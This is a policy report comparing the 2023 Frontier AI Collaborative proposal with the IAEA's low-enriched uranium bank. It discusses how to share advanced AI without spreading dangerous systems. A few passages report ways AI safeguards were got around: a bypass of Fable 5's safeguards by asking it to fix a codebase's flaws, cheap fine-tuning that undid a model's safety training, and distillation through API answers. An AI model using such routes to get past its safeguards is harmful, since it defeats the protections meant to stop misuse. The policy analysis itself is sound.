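# The Frontier AI Collaborative and the Nuclear Fuel Bank: A 2023 Proposal for International Access to Advanced AI

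## What did the 2023 paper propose?

The Frontier AI Collaborative is a proposed partnership of governments and companies that would acquire or develop advanced artificial intelligence (AI) and share it with societies that the industry would otherwise leave out. Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) described it as one of four possible international bodies in *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, a July 2023 white paper. They named the nuclear fuel bank of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) as one of the Collaborative's precedents. The IAEA promotes the peaceful use of nuclear technology and checks that states do not use it for weapons. Its fuel bank holds a reserve of reactor fuel for states whose ordinary supply has failed.

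Comparisons of this kind were common at the time. In the spring, three cofounders of the AI company OpenAI, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, had called for an IAEA for "superintelligence", meaning AI well beyond human ability. António Guterres, the Secretary-General of the United Nations, soon backed the idea, according to the Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Others wanted an AI project modelled on CERN, the European particle physics laboratory. When Google DeepMind announced the white paper on 11 July, Ho (2023), in *Exploring institutions for global AI governance*, called such analogies a useful start but warned that AI will be unlike aviation, particle physics or nuclear technology. The paper therefore first considers which benefits and risks of AI call for international management, then which governance functions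 these require, and finally which organisations could best perform them.

Lewis Ho, a researcher at Google DeepMind, wrote the paper with Robert Trager, Joslyn Barnhart, Allan Dafoe, Miles Brundage, Yoshua Bengio, Gillian Hadfield, Rumman Chowdhury, Allison Carnegie, Duncan Snidal and Margaret Levi. They worked at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and the universities of Oxford, Montréal, Toronto, Columbia, Harvard and Stanford. Two leading AI developers therefore employed people who worked on a proposal for an international body to buy access from companies like them, which is relevant to the Collaborative's contracts.

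The paper seems to have remained a preprint. In November 2025, the computer science bibliography dblp listed no journal version on *Allison Carnegie*, its page for one of the paper's authors. dblp might not cover a political science journal, but Gabriel and Kasirzadeh (2026), who work at Google DeepMind themselves, still cited the preprint in *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology* in July 2026.

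### Basic terms

"Advanced AI" here means roughly what *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls frontier AI, the most capable of the systems that can perform a wide variety of tasks. Building and running such a system takes compute, meaning chips, software and data centres. Training adjusts a model's weights, the numbers that largely determine what the model produces from a given input. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run and alter the model.

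A developer that does not want to hand over copies of its model can offer access through an application programming interface (API). The customer's software sends requests to the developer's servers and receives answers, while the weights stay on those servers. The developer can still refuse a request or close an account, but it loses that power over anyone who has the weights.

A technology is dual-use if it serves both peaceful and harmful purposes, and uranium enrichment is the usual example. Natural uranium contains only about 0.7 percent uranium-235, the form that can sustain a chain reaction. Nearly all the rest is uranium-238, which is slightly heavier. Enrichment plants spin uranium gas in centrifuges, which push the uranium-238 outward. The lighter fraction passes from machine to machine until its share of uranium-235 is high enough. The US Department of Energy's *Uranium Enrichment,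 Explained* (2025) puts nearly all commercial reactor fuel at 3 to 5 percent uranium-235, and counts everything under 20 percent as low enriched uranium (LEU). Weapons-grade uranium is above 90 percent.

A country that has mastered centrifuges can arrange them to make either reactor fuel or the 25 kilograms of weapon-grade uranium that are enough for a bomb, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Uranium Enrichment* (2021). Enrichment takes the most work at the beginning, when there is the most uranium-238 to remove, according to the nuclear security specialist Sébastien Philippe in WTOP's *A primer on uranium enrichment as Iran’s nuclear program faces scrutiny* (2026). So a state that enriches uranium for its power stations has already done the most laborious part of the enrichment a weapon would need, even though its LEU could not be used in one.

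Other states cannot tell from the equipment what its owner intends, so they want someone to check. The IAEA does this through safeguards, which are technical measures for verifying that a state neither misuses its nuclear facilities nor diverts nuclear material from peaceful uses. States accept safeguards by signing agreements. The measures include on-site inspections, nuclear material accounting, surveillance, environmental sampling and seals that show tampering (US Department of Energy, 2021). According to the IAEA's *Safeguards explained*, the work follows a yearly cycle. The agency compares what it knows about a state with the state's declarations, decides what to verify, carries out inspections and other checks, and then draws a conclusion about whether the state has kept its obligations.

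### Four institutions

Ho and colleagues distinguish eight functions that an international body could perform. Four concern research and the spread of technology: supporting safety research, building consensus about opportunities and risks, developing frontier AI, and distributing access to it. The other four concern rules: setting safety standards, helping states apply them, monitoring compliance, and controlling inputs such as chips. They group these functions into four institutional models, each with precedents.

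A Commission on Frontier AI would bring experts together to establish what is scientifically known about AI's opportunities and risks, as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change does for the climate. An Advanced AI Governance Organization would set safety standards, help states implement them and perhaps monitor compliance. It would resemble the International Civil Aviation Organization, the Financial Action Task Force (which sets rules against money laundering) and the IAEA. The Frontier AI Collaborative would widen access to advanced AI, much as Gavi, the vaccine alliance, and the Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria do for medicines. An AI Safety Project, similar to CERN or ITER (the international fusion experiment), would give leading researchers compute and models to work on making AI reliable and hard to misuse.

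The IAEA is a precedent for two of the four proposed institutions. For the Governance Organization, the precedent is the agency's role as an inspectorate. International inspectors might one day visit large data centres, which Ho and colleagues describe as partly analogous to IAEA safeguards. The paper cites the proposal by Altman, Brockman and Sutskever as one for an institution of this type. For the Collaborative, the only IAEA precedent is the fuel bank, a small part of the agency's work. Another precedent for the Collaborative is the Atomic Development Authority, which was proposed in 1946 to own or control dangerous nuclear activities but was never created.

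Among the models for the Collaborative, the paper describes Gavi and the Global Fund as public-private partnerships, and the fuel bank and the Atomic Development Authority as organisations that hold and control powerful technologies. The health partnerships fit the first of the Collaborative's two objectives and the nuclear bodies fit the second, although the paper does not make this connection.

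### The Collaborative's two objectives

The first objective is to spread beneficial technology. Advanced AI costs so much to develop that many societies cannot build their own and must rely on what private firms in other countries choose to offer. Ho and colleagues give three reasons why this may serve them badly. First, the systems may not suit them, because they reflect the wrong values, handle the local language poorly or work less well in some places than in others. Second, the price may be too high for broad use. Third, firms that want to protect proprietary information may not allow deep access to their models, and may restrict even API access for fear that a customer will train a cheaper imitation on a model's answers. Local developers would then be unable to adapt the models to socially valuable uses.

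Cheaper subscriptions would solve only the second of these three problems, so the Collaborative would do several things. It would pool money from member states and international development programmes. It would contract with AI developers for access to suitable technology or pay them to create it, and it might develop systems of its own. (The paper's table of functions marks distributing access as a "yes" for this objective and developing frontier AI as a "maybe".) It would also set fair prices, work with local businesses, charities and governments to find out what people need, and pay for education and infrastructure so that people could use the technology.

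The proposal's example is Gavi, which funds vaccine innovation and negotiates bulk contracts with drug companies on behalf of low-income countries, particularly through advance market commitments. These are promises to buy a product on set terms once it exists, and they give manufacturers a reason to make products that would otherwise have no market. In principle, such commitments could lead to, for example, an AI model that works well in a language whose speakers have little money to spend. Pooling resources might also help with scarce skills, since few people worked on AI safety in 2023 and a small country had little chance of hiring them.

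The second objective, which the paper presents as more speculative, is legitimate international access to powerful AI. It concerns relations among states, which Ho and colleagues think a Collaborative might improve in three ways.

One option is to reward states with access to the Collaborative's technology if they join a governance regime, which could mean agreeing to regulate AI more strictly or to restrict its military development. This ties the Collaborative to the Governance Organization, which would otherwise have some trouble persuading states to adopt its standards or submit to monitoring. The offer is worth something only if states cannot easily get the same technology elsewhere. According to the paper, a small number of countries hold most of the cloud computing industry and the chip supply chain behind it.

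Second, a neutral coalition with powerful AI of its own might reduce the pressure on states to race. Falling behind would be less of a disaster for any one state, and no single competitor could gain as much power. The paper leaves open how far behind the leaders the coalition could be and still have this effect.

The third is defence. Experts with early access to the Collaborative's systems would have a head start in studying the threats likely to come from similar systems elsewhere. The systems could also repair security flaws in critical infrastructure, detect disinformation campaigns, spot misuse or failures of AI already in use, and help monitor compliance with AI regulations. These defences would matter most if training costs fell so sharply that many people could build dangerous models, because controls on the few large developers would no longer be enough.

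The two objectives require different levels of technology. A health service that wants a translation tool can do well with a modest model, but a coalition trying to stabilize an arms race needs one close to the best available. The paper assigns both objectives to one institution and does not say which should take priority if they conflict. The second objective carries a greater risk of spreading harmful systems.

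### The doubt about access, and the paper's caution

Ho and colleagues acknowledge the weakness of the first objective. Underserved populations face much deeper obstacles to benefiting from AI than a lack of access. A Collaborative would have to understand what its member countries need, build their capacity to absorb the technology, and support local businesses that could use it. This would be expensive, and they doubt that the Collaborative could compete with other development initiatives at improving people's lives. The same money might do more good if it were spent on schools or power lines, though they do not put it so bluntly.

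Later evidence mostly supports the doubt, though unevenly. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) found it unclear whether AI infrastructure in poorer countries would increase local talent or go unused for want of skilled people, and noted that basic electricity grids and internet networks alone would cost a country like Nigeria billions of dollars. That finding concerns AI research and development, which is much more demanding than using a finished product. Bengio and colleagues report that over half the population uses AI in some countries, while the rate is probably still below 10 percent across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America. It matters a good deal whether price, language or lack of an internet connection causes this gap, but the figures don't show which.

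Price may not be the main barrier, at least for chatbots. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh observe that markets have already brought certain consumer versions of AI into wide use around the world. They also point out that two billion people have no internet access, so a discount on a model won't reach them. They conclude that markets alone will probably not be enough and that running these systems in more places requires investment in infrastructure. This is close to what the 2023 paper proposes for the Collaborative, but it also means that much of the budget might be spent on things other than AI.

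The paper is tentative throughout. Its four institutions are "idealized models", and existing or new organisations could take on their roles. Functions could also move between them. For example, the Collaborative would probably do safety research anyway, and with more resources it might grow into the Safety Project. Ho and colleagues say that the Collaborative may be a viable way to spread AI's benefits, but that its viability under the second objective is unclear. They also say that their list of functions is not exhaustive and that they are not arguing that their grouping is the most promising.

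A month later, Ho (2023) summarized the paper for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute under the same title, *International Institutions for Advanced AI*. Ho still listed as open questions which of the models fit present needs, how to design them in practice, and whether anyone could resolve the doubts about their viability. Design work on the Collaborative had hardly begun, and the paper gives it no budget, voting rule or list of members.

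## How does the nuclear fuel bank work, and how far does the comparison hold?

The fuel bank has a budget and a rulebook, so it might serve as a precedent that fills some of these gaps, but Ho and colleagues mention it only twice. A footnote to the executive summary lists it among "organizations that hold dangerous technologies", and one sentence in the section on the Collaborative uses similar words. Their only source on the bank is Rauf (2015), *From 'Atoms for Peace' to an IAEA Nuclear Fuel Bank*, an article by the official who coordinated the IAEA's work on fuel supply from 2003 to 2012. They do not discuss the bank's purpose, which is fuel assurance, a guarantee that a state complying with set conditions can obtain reactor fuel if its normal supply fails.

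The proposal's description of the bank is also slightly inaccurate. The dangerous technology in this field is uranium enrichment, and the bank has no centrifuges. It stores sixty steel cylinders of low-enriched uranium in a warehouse in eastern Kazakhstan.

### From Eisenhower's speech to the 2019 stock

The idea of a nuclear bank is older than the IAEA. In December 1953 President Eisenhower proposed to the United Nations that governments give some of their uranium to a new agency, which would store and protect it and allocate it to agriculture, medicine and, in particular, electricity for "the power-starved areas of the world". This is much closer to the Collaborative than anything the IAEA later built, because rich countries would contribute uranium and the agency would distribute it to countries that lacked it.

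The idea returned half a century later with a different purpose. In 2003 Mohamed ElBaradei, then the IAEA's Director General, called for a system that would guarantee fuel supplies and leave states free to choose their own fuel policy, while limiting the number of new enrichment plants. A state that fears losing its fuel supply has a legitimate reason to enrich uranium itself, and a reliable guarantee would remove that reason. According to Rauf, about a dozen proposals followed over the next four years.

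The proposal that became the bank began in September 2006, when the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit organisation, offered $50 million from the investor Warren Buffett on condition that the IAEA raise another $100 million. By May 2009 the agency had the pledges: $49.5 million from the United States, 25 million euros from the European Union, $10 million each from Kuwait and the United Arab Emirates, and $5 million from Norway. The IAEA's Board of Governors approved the bank on 3 December 2010.

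Negotiations with Kazakhstan, which had volunteered as host, then took nearly three and a half years. Rauf blames inexperience on both sides and the agency's own demands. The two parties signed an agreement in August 2015, and the IAEA bought the uranium in 2018. The IAEA dates the bank's opening to 17 October 2019, when the first 32 cylinders arrived. The other 28 followed on 10 December and brought the stock to 90 tonnes, thirteen years after Buffett's offer. Jawerth, in *Fully Stocked and Operational*, puts the donors' initial pledges at $150 million, enough to cover the set-up and the estimated running costs until 2036.

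Rauf was unhappy with how the agency handled this money. The agency's external auditor had warned in 2011 that the project carried high risks. Four years later, as far as Rauf could tell, the secretariat (the IAEA's staff) had still not given the board detailed financial plans or explained how it would buy the uranium, and it deflected questions by citing confidentiality. A Collaborative would probably face the same difficulty, because it would negotiate with a handful of AI companies that prefer to keep prices and terms secret, and its members would have to judge whether it had paid too much.

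### Requests and conditions

Suppose that a state's usual supplier stops delivering. The state must first try the market and other governments. If they all fail it, it can apply to the IAEA's Director General, who checks the request against the board's criteria and keeps the board informed. The IAEA lists five:

- exceptional circumstances have disrupted the supply of LEU to a nuclear power plant;
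- the state cannot obtain LEU by any other means;
- the state has a comprehensive safeguards agreement, which will cover the supplied LEU;
- the agency's latest safeguards report found no diversion of declared nuclear material there;
- the board has no safeguards issue concerning that state under consideration.

The state then signs a supply agreement and pays the full cost of restocking the bank. The Ulba Metallurgical Plant, which runs the warehouse, prepares the cylinders only after payment, then sends them by train to a facility that can turn the LEU into fuel. The bank doesn't supply finished fuel, so it cannot help a state that can't find anyone willing to fabricate fuel for its type of reactor.

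According to Rauf, the supply agreement allows the state to use the LEU only to make fuel for the power plant that lost its supply. The state may not use it for weapons or any other military purpose, and without the IAEA's consent it may not enrich the LEU further, reprocess it or pass it on. The restrictions also cover the plutonium that forms in the fuel while the reactor runs. The state must also meet IAEA standards for safety and physical protection, and the agency can report a breach to the UN Security Council. Rauf considers these conditions stricter than any national export controls.

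The reserve holds ninety tonnes, enough to fill the core of one large reactor or to reload a running reactor three times. The market supplied more than 380 reloads a year when Rauf wrote, so the whole bank amounts to less than one percent of a year's trade. The IAEA wanted it small because a key principle of the bank is that it must not distort the commercial market. The bank could keep one power station going for a few years, but it couldn't replace a major exporter that had cut off a dozen countries.

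### The record so far

No state seems to have ever used the bank. The Astana Times' *IAEA Low-Enriched Uranium Bank Stores 90 Tons of Nuclear Fuel*, published no later than 2025, reported the Ulba plant's statement that nobody had requested the reserve since it opened in 2019. In September 2026, a Kazakh official told the IAEA's General Conference that the bank contributes to fuel security. Kemelova (2026), *Kazakhstan Highlights New Stage of Nuclear Development at IAEA Conference*, mentions no delivery from the bank.

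The arrangement looks secure. An IAEA team that inspected the site in September 2025 was pleased with how the bank was functioning but also made recommendations, according to the Ulba Metallurgical Plant's *Mission complete* (2025). The host agreement, whose Russian text is the IAEA's *Соглашение между Международным агентством по атомной энергии и Правительством Республики Казахстан* (2017), took effect on 31 January 2017. It runs for ten years and then renews automatically for another ten, unless one party gives notice at least a year before the term ends. That deadline passed in January 2026 and neither side appears to have given notice, so the agreement should renew within weeks, when the first term ends in January 2027.

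The fuel bank has not distributed any uranium in seven years, which makes it an awkward precedent for distributing a technology. It may still be worth having, as an insurance policy can be even if its owner never claims on it. But nobody has seen whether the agency could release the uranium quickly in a political crisis, and the bank's records can't show whether any government dropped plans for an enrichment plant because the bank existed.

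The bank's location raises another doubt. Kazakhstan is landlocked, so the uranium must cross Russia or China to reach most customers. The IAEA has transit agreements with both countries, and Rauf reports that the Russian one rules out any interference with the cargo. But Russia is also one of the few countries that enrich uranium commercially, so a state that turns to the bank after a dispute with Russia might have to rely on Russian railways or use the route through China.

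### The right to enrich

Many developing states distrusted fuel banks from the start. Article IV of the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises an "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy, which these states take to include enrichment. They feared that suppliers would use a guaranteed fuel supply to argue that nobody needed a new enrichment plant, and then refuse to sell the equipment for one. Countries without plants would then have to keep buying fuel from those that already had them.

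When the IAEA board approved the bank, it stressed that fuel assurances supplement states' rights under Article IV of the Non-Proliferation Treaty and do not limit their choices about the fuel cycle. A state that enriches uranium at home can still qualify, but its safeguards record must be clean.

States can use the bank without giving up their right to enrich uranium. This made the bank acceptable but weakened it as a tool against proliferation, because it can only make enrichment less attractive. The Collaborative's second objective would involve a harder bargain, because access would be a reward for accepting restrictions. Developing states could object to this much as they objected to early plans for fuel banks. The Collaborative could not respond as the IAEA did, because access without restrictions would no longer give states a reason to join a governance regime.

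### Supplier consent

A guarantee of supply is weak if a third party can veto the delivery. Governments that export nuclear material often attach conditions, known in the trade as "flags", that still apply after the sale. One flag requires the buyer to get the exporting government's consent before passing the material on. In 2009 ElBaradei said the IAEA would buy LEU for the bank only from vendors who could supply it free of conditions that conflicted with the bank's purpose. Some supplier states later argued that the agency would have to respect their conditions, including the consent requirement.

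The secretariat refused. It argued that eligibility for fuel should depend only on the board's criteria, since a state that had fallen out with an exporter would gain nothing from a bank that needed the same exporter's permission. Rauf, who had worked on the secretariat's side, agreed and cited Russia's separate reserve at Angarsk in Siberia as a precedent. Russia owns that uranium but has authorised the IAEA in advance to transfer it to states that meet the agency's criteria.

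The model supply agreement complicates the principle. One clause subjects the LEU to whatever conditions the IAEA needs to meet its obligations to the states where the uranium originated or was processed. Rauf insists that this does not bring in national export controls, citing an internal secretariat note from 2012, but an exporting government might read the clause differently. The agency eventually bought LEU from France's Orano and from Kazakhstan's Kazatomprom, whose uranium had been enriched in Russia. It is unclear whether either contract gave a supplier state any say over later deliveries.

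The Collaborative would face a worse version of this problem, although Ho and colleagues do not discuss it. The IAEA owns the uranium in Kazakhstan, and under the host agreement the government may not confiscate it or apply export bans to it. A Collaborative that bought API access would not own the model, which would remain subject to the law of the company's home country. If that government prohibited service to a member of the Collaborative, the member would lose access the same day. Governments already use such powers over AI hardware. By 2023, the United States, Japan and the Netherlands had restricted sales of certain AI chips or chipmaking equipment to China.

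So the Collaborative would need a promise from the developers' governments as well as a contract with the developers. One possible model is the Angarsk arrangement, in which the government agrees beforehand that anyone who meets the common criteria may be supplied. Britain's Nuclear Fuel Assurance may be a better one. Under it, Britain undertakes not to interrupt commercial enrichment contracts and keeps no stockpile, and API access is also a continuing service that can be interrupted. Governments would be unlikely to give up their veto without something in return. In the nuclear case, the IAEA could offer them conditions at least as strict as their own, and a Collaborative would need rules that exporters trusted as much.

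### The bank and the Collaborative compared

The two institutions differ on nearly every practical point.

| | Fuel bank | Frontier AI Collaborative, as proposed in 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | To back up the commercial market in reactor fuel | To bring advanced AI to underserved societies and, more speculatively, to give a broad coalition controlled access to powerful AI |
| What triggers supply | An exceptional disruption, when no other source is available | A lasting gap in what the market offers; no emergency is necessary |
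| Who qualifies | IAEA member states with comprehensive safeguards and no open safeguards issues | Underserved groups and countries; possibly only states that join a governance regime |
| Who pays | Donors paid for the first stock; the recipient pays the full cost of replacing what it takes | Member states and development programmes pool funds; users pay an equitable price |
| Conditions | Peaceful use, safeguards, safety and physical protection | Mostly undecided; the paper suggests tight security for model weights and perhaps the exclusion of states with non-peaceful aims |
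| What the recipient can then do | Make fuel for one named power plant | Use the systems and perhaps adapt them to local needs |

The rows on purpose and payment matter most. The bank insures customers who can already pay for fuel in a market that normally works. It does nothing for a country that can't afford to build a reactor or to buy uranium for one it has. The Collaborative's first objective concerns people whom the market leaves out even when it is working normally. A body that charged them the full replacement cost and waited for an emergency would not help them.

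LEU and AI models also differ in how long they stay useful. LEU does not deteriorate, so the IAEA can fill its cylinders once and store them until they are needed. A reserve of AI models would need constant replacement. Ho and colleagues observe that models at the frontier a year earlier were already outdated and widely available. If the reserve took thirteen years to set up, as the bank did, any models chosen at the start would be obsolete when it opened. However, a model does not need to be restocked after use, and the continuing cost is the compute that runs it.

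Gavi and the Global Fund fit the first objective much better. In their 2023 review *International AI Institutions*, Matthijs Maas and José Jaime Villalobos distinguish two kinds of institution that distribute a technology. Some aim to give unrestricted access, often to those in greatest need, while others set conditions because a recipient could misuse the technology. They count Gavi and the Global Fund among the unrestricted distributors and suggest the fuel bank as an example of a conditional one.

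Gavi's support is not strictly "unrestricted," since its rules limit eligibility to poor countries, and a recipient's own contribution rises with its national income. The Global Fund likewise allocates grants by disease burden and a country's means. The fuel bank's rules select states that other states have reason to trust. A Collaborative could follow the health funds in its finances and choice of beneficiaries, and the bank in how it screens recipients when the technology is dangerous. Vaccine programs offer little guidance on such screening, because a clinic can't turn measles vaccine into a weapon. Whether limits on use like the bank's could be enforced for AI is a separate question.

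### The Atomic Development Authority

Both times Ho and colleagues mention the bank, they pair it with the Atomic Development Authority, for which they cite a working paper on the Baruch Plan by Waqar Zaidi and their co-author Allan Dafoe. Their phrase about holding dangerous technologies describes the Authority far better than the bank. An American committee under Dean Acheson, with advisers led by David Lilienthal, proposed the Authority in March 1946. They thought inspection alone would fail if states ran their own enrichment plants, because inspectors would always have to guess what the owners intended. The Authority would therefore own or manage the dangerous activities, from uranium mines to the plants that made bomb material, and license states to carry out the safer ones. A national enrichment plant would then be a violation whatever its purpose.

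Bernard Baruch presented a version of the plan to the United Nations that June, adding a provision that no state could veto the punishment of a violation. The United States would keep its bombs until the system of control was working. The Soviet Union wanted nuclear weapons banned and existing ones destroyed first. It also refused to give up its veto or accept such extensive foreign control over its industry. The UN's atomic energy commission endorsed the plan at the end of 1946, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan went no further without Soviet consent. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949.

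The bank could succeed where the Authority failed partly because it didn't require any state to give up a plant, a weapon or a right. For the same reason, it leaves the dangerous technology where it was. Rauf supported the bank, but he thought real security would require multilateral control of every enrichment and plutonium separation plant, and a treaty banning the production of weapons material. Those measures are much closer to the 1946 plan than to the bank's store of sixty cylinders.

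The Collaborative falls between the fuel bank and the Authority. It might hold a powerful system of its own, which is more than the bank does, but the 2023 paper does not ask AI companies to hand over theirs. The Authority's protective value depended on its monopoly. A Collaborative with one strong model among several private ones could give its members a second supplier, but it could not stop others from building or selling a dangerous system.

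## Can access to advanced AI be shared without spreading dangerous systems?

A Collaborative might also spread dangerous systems itself, because both of its objectives require it to widen access to advanced AI. Ho and colleagues doubt that it could do this safely if the most powerful systems are general-purpose, dual-use and easy to copy. The problem depends on all three properties. The Collaborative could give anyone a system that could only translate, and it could lend out and monitor a dangerous model that was as hard to copy as a centrifuge plant. But outsiders might imitate a widely used model by studying its answers, or steal the weights from the computers that run it.

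The second objective makes this worse, because it includes defence against dangerous AI. A model that finds security flaws for a power station's engineers will find the same flaws for someone who wants to cause a blackout. Ho and colleagues expect developers to build protective systems from highly capable general-purpose models, which would make those systems exceptionally open to misuse. A weaker model would be safer to share, but it might miss flaws that an attacker with a stronger model would find.

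The American AI company Anthropic has already faced this choice with its Mythos Preview model. *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the model found thousands of software vulnerabilities and that Anthropic let only about 200 organisations use it, including the US government. This restriction kept the model away from most attackers, but it also excluded most of the world's grid operators.

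### The proposed remedies

Ho and colleagues suggest several remedies, and each would cost the Collaborative some of its breadth or legitimacy.

The 2023 proposal calls for the Collaborative to have a clear mandate, so that it applies its controls consistently. This is easy for the fuel bank, which supplies one material in one kind of emergency. A Collaborative limited to translation and crop advice could have a mandate almost as clear and could use modest models, but it would give up the second objective, defence against dangerous AI. Pursuing that objective would require the riskiest models, and no wording of the mandate would make them safer.

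Members would also need to understand the risks well, since they would have to accept restrictions that reduce the benefits of membership. A country with few AI specialists would have to rely on others to judge what is dangerous, so the members with large AI industries would probably make the decisions. Understanding the risks also doesn't guarantee restraint, since a government that knows what a model could do to an electricity grid may want it for that reason.

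Restrictions on moving the weights would do most to prevent copying. However, one of the paper's criticisms of private firms is that they may not allow the deep access that local developers need to adapt a model. A Collaborative that restricted its weights would have to deny developers the same access, though for a better reason. It could instead let them adapt models inside its own facilities, or give them older models and restrict only the new ones. Ho and colleagues similarly argue that researchers in their proposed AI Safety Project who study a model's internal workings need its weights, but may not need the latest model.

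The paper also suggests excluding states that are likely to want AI for non-peaceful purposes, or admitting only those that join a governance regime. Read literally, the exclusion would cover most countries with a modern military, including the United States and China. A coalition without those two would probably have to buy its models from American or Chinese companies, even if it looked neutral. A narrower reading would require someone to judge each government's intentions. The fuel bank mostly avoids such judgements by relying on a state's safeguards record, but no comparable record exists for AI.

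Membership of a governance regime is a fairer test, because a state can choose to meet it. But the countries with the least expertise would struggle most to set up the necessary regulators, so underserved societies might be the last to qualify. They would need help with compliance first. Ho and colleagues also warn, in discussing the Governance Organization, that a club of like-minded countries may struggle to enlist others later, although it makes decisions more easily.

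### Uranium, chips and weights

The fuel bank can hand over its uranium and still keep some control, largely because of what uranium is physically.

| | LEU | AI chips | Model weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can inspectors count it? | Yes, by mass and enrichment | Yes, although chips emit no radiation to help detectors find them | Not reliably; anyone with a copy can make more |
| Does use consume it? | Yes, in a reactor | No, but chips wear out and become outdated | No |
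| What does misuse require? | An enrichment plant, to make material for a bomb | Enough chips and electricity to train or run a harmful model | Computers to run the model, and perhaps a little extra training |
| Can the supplier recall it? | Yes in principle, until the reactor uses it | Yes in principle | No, once copies are out of its control |

If a tonne of low-enriched uranium (LEU) goes missing, the accounts no longer balance. A reactor uses up the fuel and leaves some plutonium behind, but a state would need another plant to extract it. Model weights, by contrast, are a file that a state can alter in an ordinary data centre, usually by fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on a small set of examples. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) reports that in a 2024 experiment by Qi and colleagues, ten examples and less than 20 cents were enough to undermine the safety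 training of an OpenAI model.

Chips are much closer to nuclear equipment. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024), which shares four authors with the 2023 proposal, compares a chip to a centrifuge and a data centre to an enrichment plant. Large data centres are easy to detect, suppliers can refuse to sell chips, and inspectors can measure computing power. The chip supply chain is also unusually narrow. Some steps in making advanced chips depended on a single company, while each of the dual-use goods controlled by the Nuclear Suppliers Group, a body of exporting countries, has between 6 and 59 manufacturers.

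The same paper found no obvious nuclear parallel to the release of model weights. Bomb designs differ because a government that has one must still obtain the uranium or plutonium, and in past cases the information alone was often not enough. Someone who has a model's weights can skip training, the most expensive step, and running the model takes far less compute. Sastry and colleagues also expected better hardware and algorithms to make controls on chips less effective over time.

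A bank of computing time would therefore resemble the fuel bank more closely than a bank of models would. The Collaborative could measure what it supplied, members could use each hour only once, and the Collaborative could stop supplying a member that broke the rules. But computing time alone would not give a country a useful model.

### An example: the software of a power grid

Suppose a country with no AI developer of its own asks for a model to find flaws in the software that runs its power grid. This is a specific, peaceful purpose, much like fuelling one named reactor. Conditions like the fuel bank's would restrict the model to that purpose and forbid the country to alter it or pass it on. They would also require the country to keep the model secure and allow inspections.

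With API access, the provider could enforce most of this. It could admit only named engineers, record their requests, refuse suspicious ones and close the account. The country couldn't alter, lose or resell the weights because it would never have them. The restriction on what the system is used for would be harder to enforce, because grid operators in different countries often buy software from the same manufacturers. A list of flaws in one country's grid may also describe its neighbour's, and the provider can't control what happens to the list.

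The country would also have to trust the provider, because it would be sending its power grid's code to a foreign company. When customers use Anthropic's Fable 5 model, for example, the company keeps their data for 30 days to help it detect misuse.

Continued supply would be the bigger worry. On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend all foreign nationals' access to Fable 5 and the related Mythos 5, even inside the United States. To comply, Anthropic disabled both models for every customer, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The order gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic understood that someone had bypassed Fable's safeguards, essentially by asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. The country in this example wants to use the model for the same task. Anthropic objected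 that other models could also do this and that defenders used them this way every day.

The interruption affected users unevenly. Constantin reported that Dragos, a company that protects industrial systems, kept its access to Mythos Preview, while the European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, was among those cut off. Two weeks after the order, the US government allowed Anthropic to supply some "trusted" American firms, according to the South China Morning Post's *US eases ban on AI model Mythos feared to aid cyberattacks* (2026). Access began to return more widely on 1 July, after the government lifted the controls, according to Stanciuc's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* (2026). Most customers can manage without a particular model for nineteen days, but the gap might be more serious for a grid operator halfway through its repairs, especially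 if an attacker had a similar model from another source.

A secured international centre would offer more assurance. The Collaborative could keep a copy of the model there under a host agreement like Kazakhstan's, and engineers from the recipient country could visit or connect remotely. The staff could enforce the same limits as an API provider, let engineers adapt the model on site, and open the building to inspectors. If the developer's government had consented in advance, a later order to the developer would not necessarily stop the centre from running its copy. The recipient country would still depend on the host government for access, and on the developer for repairs and newer models. An order as broad as the one in June could stop the developer from providing either.

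The centre would also be an attractive target, since a thief would need to succeed only once. Gomes discusses trusted execution environments, sealed parts of a processor that protect data while the computer works on it. Most of them run on ordinary processors, and graphics chips were on average twelve times faster in tests with DeepSeek's models. Gomes considers the method practical for smaller models but not yet for frontier ones. A centre with a frontier model would have to rely heavily on guards, vetted staff and isolated networks.

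Delivering the model's weights to the country would give it the most secure supply. The model would keep working whatever a foreign government decided, and the grid's code would never have to leave the country. But running the model would require suitable computers, which many countries lack. Gomes cites a 2024 count that found public cloud regions in only 39 countries, 30 of which had the graphics chips that AI uses.

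But after delivery, the Collaborative would have to trust countries to keep most of the conditions. It could screen them beforehand and deny the next version to one that misbehaved, but it couldn't tell whether engineers had removed the safeguards, looked for weaknesses in a neighbour's power grid or given away a copy. Licence terms are a poor substitute for monitoring. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) reports that Chinese users allegedly used Meta's downloadable models for military purposes, although Meta's licence prohibited it.

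API access is thus the easiest form to control, but it gives the least assurance of supply, because whoever can block misuse can also cut off access altogether. The fuel bank largely avoids this trade-off. A state that has received its LEU can run a reactor on it for years, and the IAEA can still inspect the material. For AI, the secured centre comes closest to providing both control and assurance, but only if the host and the developer's government both honour their commitments.

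### Distillation

API access doesn't fully contain a model either, because a developer can train another model on its answers, a technique called distillation. Ho and colleagues cited Alpaca, a small model that Stanford researchers trained this way in 2023. By 2026, governments were in dispute over the practice.

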